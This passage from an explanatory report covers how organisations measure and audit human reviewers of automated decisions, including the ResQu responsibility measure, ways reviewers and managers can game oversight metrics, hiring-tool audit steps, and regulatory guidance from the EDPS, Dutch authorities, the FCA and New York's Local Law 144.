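The measures can mislead when a system makes few mistakes. If the software is wrong in 2 percent of 1,000 cases and the reviewer's first view is right in 60 percent of those, the reviewer has only 12 opportunities to resist bad advice. Following the bad advice in one more of those cases lowers the score by about 8 percentage points. Reviewers who know advice is coming may also put little effort into their first view. They will then correct many careless mistakes after seeing the advice, and will seem better at accepting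 good advice than if they had thought first.

An organisation that does not know the right answers can still calculate how often reviewers who first disagree with the software switch to its answer, but it cannot tell whether those switches are improvements.

### The responsibility measure

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure that estimates how much of the uncertainty about the outcome remains once someone knows everything the system contributed. The measure needs neither a record of the person's first view nor a known right answer.

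The measure uses entropy, a standard way to quantify uncertainty. Here H stands for entropy, not for the share of errors caught. If Z is the outcome and *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible result, then:

H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 90 percent chance of happening has about 0.47, and a certain event has 0. If X is the system's information, H(Z|X) is the average entropy of the outcome that remains for someone who knows X. The measure is the ratio of the two:

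responsibility = H(Z|X) ÷ H(Z)

(Douer and Meyer write Y for the system's information.)

Suppose a system recommends approval in half of all cases and rejection in the other half, and a reviewer agrees with each kind of recommendation 95 percent of the time. Half of the final outcomes are still approvals, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the outcome has probabilities of 95 and 5 percent, so H(Z|X) is:

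−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

The responsibility score is therefore 0.29. Other rates of agreement give these scores:

| Agreement with the system | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

The score of 0.29 is much higher than the override rate of 5 percent because a rare override is hard to predict from the recommendation. Douer and Meyer intend the measure to describe causal contribution, which they distinguish from moral and legal responsibility, so the score does not mean that the reviewer deserves 29 percent of the blame for a bad outcome.

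The last row shows the measure's main flaw, which is that it cannot distinguish useful judgment from noise. A reviewer who ignores the system and flips a coin agrees with it half the time and scores 1, the maximum, because the outcome no longer depends on the system. A reviewer who does the opposite of what the system recommends in 95 percent of cases scores 0.29, the same as one who agrees in 95 percent.

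In their theoretical analysis, Douer and Meyer avoid the coin problem by assuming a rational person who makes the best use of the system. This person's responsibility rises with their sensitivity, d′, and falls as the system's sensitivity rises. In the example Douer and Meyer calculate, responsibility drops below 20 percent once the system's sensitivity is more than twice the person's. A low score can therefore be the right result if the system is much better at the task.

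Real people do not always behave this way, as Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found with 60 students. The students acted as quality inspectors and judged from the height of a rectangle whether a product was defective. The task was easy for half of them and hard for the other half. Everyone worked with both a weak and a strong system, which showed a red or green signal. The researchers compared each group's measured responsibility with the score for the best possible use of the system:

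| Person's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Best possible use | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The students with the hard task contributed almost four times as much as they should have when they used the strong system. Together, the students and the system had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so the students would have done better by always following its signal. An employer that rewarded high responsibility scores would have rewarded these students for making the results worse.

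The score also depends on the mix of recommendations. Suppose the system recommends rejection in 90 percent of cases instead of half, and the reviewer still agrees with each kind of recommendation 95 percent of the time. H(Z|X) remains 0.29, but H(Z) falls to 0.58 because most outcomes are now rejections, so responsibility rises to 0.49. A department that receives mostly weak applications could therefore appear to have more independent reviewers than one with a balanced mix.

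The measure counts only what the person adds beyond the system's information. A reviewer can therefore score low without copying the system, if both reached the same conclusions independently. This makes the measure useful for deciding whether a reviewer changes outcomes, but unfair as a test of whether they thought for themselves.

X has to include everything the system provided. Suppose software recommends rejecting all applicants who score below 60, but the manager always interviews those with 58 or 59. If the employer calculates responsibility from the recommendations alone, the manager gets credit for departing from them. If X also includes the scores, responsibility is 0 because the scores completely determine the outcome. That seems harsh, since the manager chose the cutoff, but someone could have programmed the same cutoff into the software.

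The records must also come from a period in which the reviewer and system behave consistently. A reviewer who agrees with 90 percent of recommendations in the morning and all of them in the afternoon scores 0.47 and then 0, an average of 0.23. An employer that pools the whole day finds 95 percent agreement, calculates a score of 0.29, and misses that the reviewer contributed nothing in the afternoon.

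Nor can the formula be applied to one bad decision, because a single case has no distribution of outcomes. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, discuss the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. For such cases they propose two other measures. One compares what a rational person would have believed given all the information with what they would have believed from the system's information alone or from their own alone. The other compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available action:

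reasonableness = *e*^(value of the chosen action) ÷ *e*^(value of the best action)

The best action scores 1, and an action worth one unit less scores 0.37. But the score depends on the size of the unit. If an investigator counts the same gap as two units, the score falls to 0.14. Investigators would have to agree on what each action is worth before scoring, which may be difficult after a $2 billion loss.

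### Combining the measures

The weaknesses of these measures differ, so an organisation can use one to check another. Suppose a system recommends approval and rejection equally often, and 100 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, half of each kind. The reviewers below treat both kinds alike:

| Reviewer | Override rate | Responsibility | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | Mistakes left |
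|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 1 | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Overrides 5% at random | 5% | 0.29 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Reviews carefully | 5% | 0.29 | 45 | 5 | 60 |

The override rate and the responsibility measure do not distinguish between the last two reviewers, although one leaves more than twice as many mistakes as the other. An organisation therefore needs a measure of accuracy, such as d′ and c from seeded errors or a second look at randomly chosen decisions. It should also measure influence, preferably with the two reliance measures, or otherwise with the responsibility score. Review times and workloads help explain a bad result, because a reviewer who misses errors after ten minutes with a file needs different help from one who had ten seconds. Breaking the results down by reviewer and time of day shows where the problem is.

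Any of these numbers becomes less reliable when someone's pay or job depends on it. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report the account of Debby Day, who worked there for nearly 15 years. She also had speed targets. Day corrected errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or body part. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her bosses told her to work faster, and described how a doctor could meet the target: "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." This is one former employee's account, and the files came from nurses rather than software, but someone reviewing AI outputs under a speed target would have the same reason to stop looking for errors.

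A target for more careful review can also backfire:

| Target | How a reviewer can meet it without reviewing better | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum override rate | Override harmless or random cases | Many overrides turn out to be mistaken |
| A minimum review time | Leave the file open and do something else | Decisions cluster just above the minimum |
| Agreement between reviewers | Discuss the cases first, or copy the software | Reviewers miss the same seeded errors |
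| Accepting good advice | Enter a careless first view, then switch | First views become less accurate |
| Resisting bad advice | Never change a first view | The reviewer also rejects good advice |
| A high responsibility score | Disagree at random | Accuracy falls |
| Catching seeded errors | Learn what the seeded cases look like | Real errors still get through |

Managers can game the measures too, by leaving the night shift out of the average, lowering the minimum reading time or sending reviewers only easy cases. Fixing the definitions in advance makes this harder. It also helps to respond to an unusual result by checking some of the reviewer's cases rather than by rewarding or punishing the reviewer, because reviewers with nothing to gain from a higher override rate have little reason to invent overrides.

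## Auditing human oversight

An employer that measures its own reviewers can leave out the cases that look bad, so applicants and regulators have good reason to want someone else to check. An auditor can test the model without meeting a recruiter, by running applications through it, counting its errors and comparing how often it selects men and women.

An audit of oversight examines the people who review the output, the conditions they work in and whether their review changes what happens to applicants. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and it wrongly rates 100 suitable applicants red at each. At one, recruiters have time to read the red applications and reinstate 60 of the 100, while at the other nobody opens them. An audit of the model would give both employers the same result. Because oversight differs between employers, a vendor cannot commission a single audit of it on behalf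 of all its customers.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends regular external audits. Auditors should examine how far reviewers depend on the system's output, whether they see it before forming their own view, whether the screen gives them enough information, and whether their training and workplace encourage them to object. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. Like any low override rate, this is ambiguous, and the EDPS accepts that it may reflect trust in the tool.

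### Documents, practice and performance

An auditor can collect three kinds of evidence, and each can give a different answer about the same workplace:

| | Authority to override | Time to review | Ability to spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The policy lets recruiters change any rating | The policy allows four minutes per application | Every recruiter has a training certificate |
| Observed practice | Recruiters describe what happened after they last changed a rating | The log shows that recruiters close most files within 20 seconds | A recruiter explains to the auditor what a score means |
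| Tested performance | A recruiter reverses a rating and the applicant gets an interview | Recruiters catch as many seeded errors on a busy day as on a quiet one | Recruiters catch 15 of 20 seeded errors |

Checking documents is easy and a good way to find gaps, such as a missing rule on who may stop the system. Observing ordinary work shows whether people follow the documents, but not whether they would catch an error that nobody has noticed yet. A test can show this, but only for the kinds of error the auditor thought to include. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test if the results are unclear. An auditor should probably also run a test if the checklist finds no problems but the log shows reviews lasting only 20 seconds.

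### Auditing a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer's software rated 10,000 applicants in six months, 2,500 of them green, 2,500 amber and 5,000 red. The retailer says its five recruiters make every decision.

The auditor first maps where people act by following a few applicants from the application form to the final letter. The map should be based on the system's settings rather than the policy, which may describe a process that nobody uses. At each point, the auditor notes who can act, what they see and what happens if they do nothing. Gaube and colleagues' documentation template, designed partly for auditors, covers each overseer's authority, the warning signs they receive, how often they check and how they escalate a problem. The review is probably nominal if rejection emails go out 48 hours after a red rating unless a recruiter objects, and nobody has to open the application first.

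The auditor next checks authority and workload. The auditor can ask a recruiter to change a rating in a test copy of the system and observe the result. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a manager who gets an alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person but has never learned how to correct it.

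The auditor can check the retailer's claim against the recruiters' workload before opening any files. If each of the five recruiters has two hours a week for screening, they have 260 hours between them in six months. Reading 10,000 applications at four minutes each would take about 667 hours. At most 3,900 applicants can have had a four-minute review, so the claim is doubtful for the other 6,100.

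Then the auditor samples decision files. The EDPS gives 10 percent as an example sample size and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. But if the recruiters changed 50 of the 5,000 red ratings, a random 10 percent sample would contain only about five of those changes. The auditor would learn more by reviewing all 50, plus 100 unchanged red ratings, 100 amber ratings and 50 green ratings. An experienced recruiter from outside the team should assess these 300 applications without seeing the rating or the decision.

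The auditor also reads the reasons that recruiters recorded. If 90 of the 100 unchanged red files contained the same sentence, that would suggest nominal review. Varied and specific reasons are better evidence of real review, but the analysts in the Anthropic trial gave reasons that came from the agent. The auditor should therefore look for facts that are not in the software's summary. Even if the outside recruiter finds no wrong rejections among the 100 files, the true share of wrong rejections among all unchanged reds could still be about 3 percent, or nearly 150 people.

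Sometimes the files contain too little information to judge the oversight. The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, lists three concerns that the data protection authority raised about its automated selection tools. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office could not yet demonstrate that it did. As under Colorado's rules, missing notes do not prove that nobody thought about a case, but without them the employer has little evidence that someone did.

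The auditor should interview recruiters away from their managers, and choose them from the log so that the employer cannot offer its most careful reviewer. In Poland's employment offices, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct its results, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. An auditor is unlikely to find a warning like that in a written policy. The auditor can ask recruiters which inputs affect the rating most, how often the rating is wrong, and what happened the last time they disagreed with it. If nobody can remember disagreeing, or if several recruiters separately describe being reprimanded for it, the review is probably nominal.

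Recruiters may also fear losing their jobs if they admit to skipping the red applications, and in a team of five a manager can easily guess who said what. The auditor may therefore have to report only statements that several people made or that match the log.

To analyse the logs, the auditor needs the raw records, because a dashboard may leave out awkward cases. The auditor first checks whether the log contains a decision for all 10,000 applicants, then calculates override rates, review times and differences between recruiters, and compares them with the interviews. If recruiters say they read every application but opened only 600 of the 5,000 red applications, nobody reviewed the other 4,400. Watching a recruiter work for an hour also helps, because some software may record a file as opened when the recruiter only scrolls past it.

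The sixth step is a test with seeded errors. The Dutch regulator calls this "mystery shopping" and also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before the algorithm does. Running the test twice, once in an announced session with plenty of time and once during ordinary work, helps to explain a bad result:

| Errors caught in the announced session | Errors caught during ordinary work | Likely explanation |
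|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Review works about as well as the recruiters' skill allows |
| 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Too little time, or a reason not to object |
| 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Too little skill, or missing information |

In the second case, more training would waste money, because the recruiters can already find the errors. Both the second and third cases point to nominal review, although the recruiters in the third may be trying hard. With only 20 errors in each session, small differences could easily be due to chance.

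Finally, the auditor reports how many applicants each problem affected, who should fix it and by when. A significant update requires a new audit, because recruiters may have learned to look for errors that the system no longer makes. For example, a new version might transcribe interviews accurately but mark down people who took a career break. Recruiters who had learned to spot bad transcripts would still catch the old seeded errors but miss the new errors. Audit results also become outdated when staff leave. An employer is treating the audit as a formality if it relies on an audit of version 3 while using version 5, or if it receives the same finding two years in a row without fixing the problem.

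### The EDPS's twelve assumptions

Auditors do not have to invent all their questions. The EDPS briefing lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. The table pairs each with a check that an auditor of a hiring tool could make:

| Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | Find applicants the designers may not have expected, such as people with foreign qualifications |
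| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Submit an unusual application and see whether anyone gets an alert |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Compare recruiters' views before and after they see the rating |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Count the rejections that nobody opened |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Ask what happened after the last override |
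| People and machines work better together | Compare their joint accuracy with that of each alone |
| Reviewers have suitable means to override | Reverse a rating and follow it through to the letter |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Run the test with and without the explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings | Compare the number of errors with the time available to find them |
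| Reviewers know what to do | Ask several recruiters when they would override, and compare the answers |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | Include seeded errors at the end of a long shift |
| Reviewers have intentions that fit the role | Look at their targets and bonuses |

These assumptions are unsafe as general rules, but some will hold in a given workplace, so they are worth checking. For example, explanations do not always help reviewers. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An auditor who only confirms that the software explains its ratings could therefore be crediting a feature that makes review worse.

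In May 2026 the EDPS followed the briefing with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Its roughly 40 items include a maximum workload per shift, a way to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and regular tests of how reviewers decide without the system. Under the checklist, important decisions should have more than one independent reviewer and a procedure for settling disagreements.

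The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool, and its tick-box format would make it a poor one. For example, one item covers planting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. An institution that ran this test could tick the item even if its reviewers missed every anomaly. The EDPS also warns institutions not to put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly, until they have fixed the problem.

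The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025 (*Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). The consultation version consisted largely of open questions, such as whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and the regulator said it was not a checklist. Open questions are harder than checklist items to answer with a prepared document, but two auditors using them could reach different conclusions about the same employer.

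### Draft standards

Formal standards could make audits more consistent. The European standards bodies have drafted one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, to support the AI Act. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. DIN lists sections on retrospective review, alerts, continuous monitoring, overload, and what to do when a person cannot intervene in real time. The draft also has a section on testing for automation bias, which goes further than the AI Act's requirement that overseers can remain aware of it.

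The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft may therefore do more to improve what the recruiter sees on screen than to make the workload manageable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly describes the AI Act's standards as a way for providers to show they comply.

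The standards bodies have also shortened their procedure because the AI Act's standards are urgent. They can now publish a draft without a formal vote if the response to it is positive, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then have to leave comments for the next version, so the first edition could contain weaknesses that critics had already pointed out.

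The international bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a separate document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), with comments open until 16 February 2026. It covers all types of organisations, so employers may find it more relevant, but it offers guidance rather than requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published interim advice in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

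### Trading firms that assess themselves

Trading firms have more experience with such reviews than most employers, because RTS 6 requires them to assess their own controls every year. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA read the latest self-assessments and validation reports of ten firms that trade with their own money, requested data and met the firms.

All ten firms in the Financial Conduct Authority's review had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments had improved since the regulator's previous review in 2018. But some firms' self-assessments left out whole topics, such as outsourced IT and training for compliance staff. Other firms had outdated policies or had not recorded who was responsible for a control. Some listed their algorithms without specifying who could operate them.

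The gaps in testing and expertise matter more for oversight. Some firms tested their trading algorithms under too narrow a range of simulated market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's tests. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it, so their approval may be a formality even if they have full authority and plenty of time. Some firms also had only a few people to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

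The FCA also found good practices. Some firms had external auditors review their self-assessments, which often led to recommendations that the firms then tracked. Some rechecked random samples of alerts that staff had closed, much as an auditor would recheck a recruiter's rejections.

The FCA gave each firm feedback and, where appropriate, required attestations to ensure progress. But its published findings refer to "some" or "many" firms, so readers cannot tell whether weak compliance teams were a problem at two firms or five. The FCA describes reading documents and talking to staff, but does not mention watching a trader respond to a faulty algorithm. The review is therefore fairly good evidence of how firms document and organise their controls, but weaker evidence of whether their staff would stop a runaway program in time.

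### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main practical example of compulsory audits in hiring. Employers that use an automated hiring tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. It does not examine recruiters, even though their role helps determine whether the law applies. The original proposal covered most automated hiring tools, but the final law covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do so. An employer whose recruiters approve every rating could claim that the recruiters decide, and skip the audit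 without ever having to prove the claim.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, but some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell which explanation is true, and the term "null compliance" refers to this uncertainty.

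Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find by early November 2024. These covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten.

The New York State Comptroller then examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of potential non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found 17 cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), and made 13 recommendations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

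The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to a comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Enforcement has depended on complaints, and applicants who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain. An employer that publishes nothing is therefore less likely to attract attention than one that publishes an unflattering audit.

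The published audits may also hide problems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's example calculation, which appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men for warehouse jobs, but 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men for office jobs. One sex is selected at half the other's rate for each job, but the merged rate is the same for both, at 90 of 200. Merging employers would be even more misleading in an audit of oversight, because careful recruiters at one company don't help applicants at another.

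### Who should audit, and with what access

The retailer's internal auditors know the systems and can get the logs quickly, but they may report to the executive who bought the software. An outside firm is more independent, although the retailer pays it and can replace it next year. A regulator does not depend on the retailer's money and can often compel answers, but it cannot visit every employer. Recruiters may speak more openly to a union or works council, but these bodies rarely have the expertise to analyse the logs or run a test.

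It would be sensible for internal staff to monitor the logs all year and for an outsider to choose the files, conduct the interviews and run the test. The EDPS also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit auditors' terms or rotate them, so that they do not grow too close to the organisation they audit. The drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch.

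An independent auditor can do little without access to evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules largely leave auditors to work out how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who has to negotiate all of this with a paying client is in a weak position. The retailer's contract should guarantee the auditor the raw logs, a free choice of files and interviewees, permission to insert deliberate errors, and the right to publish a summary.

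In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but the EDPS reports that the society met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

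Cost is the most practical obstacle. For the retailer, re-examining 300 files at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If the mapping, interviews, log analysis, test and report take another 150 hours, and an auditor charges £100 an hour, the audit costs £20,000, or £2 per applicant for 10,000 applicants. A small firm with 100 applicants might manage with a quarter of the work, but would still pay £50 per applicant. Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance could deter small businesses from using AI at all. Small firms that use the same software could share a set of seeded errors, though each would still need to test its own recruiters.

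### The objection that audits produce paperwork

Critics argue that checklists encourage organisations to produce documents instead of improving oversight. For a retailer, writing an override policy in an afternoon is much cheaper than giving recruiters another 400 hours. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can argue afterwards that whatever it did was the best option available.

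The objection is strong against an audit that only examines documents, but a checklist can still reveal a missing safeguard, such as the basket limit that Citigroup's London desk lacked. To do that, the checklist has to include the controls a firm should have, whereas Knight Capital's review mostly listed the ones it already had.

Auditors can also ask for an example instead of a policy, which makes it harder for employers to pass off paperwork as practice. It is harder to give a false answer to "Show me the last rating you changed and what happened to the applicant" than to "Can recruiters change a rating?" If the employer has no example, the auditor can go straight to the test.

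Tests can also become a formality unless the employer sets the pass mark beforehand. The retailer could commit to having recruiters open every red application and catch at least 14 of 20 seeded errors during ordinary work. Nobody has established the right threshold, and 14 may be too low for a decision that denies someone a job, but publishing the number in advance would let applicants and regulators dispute it.
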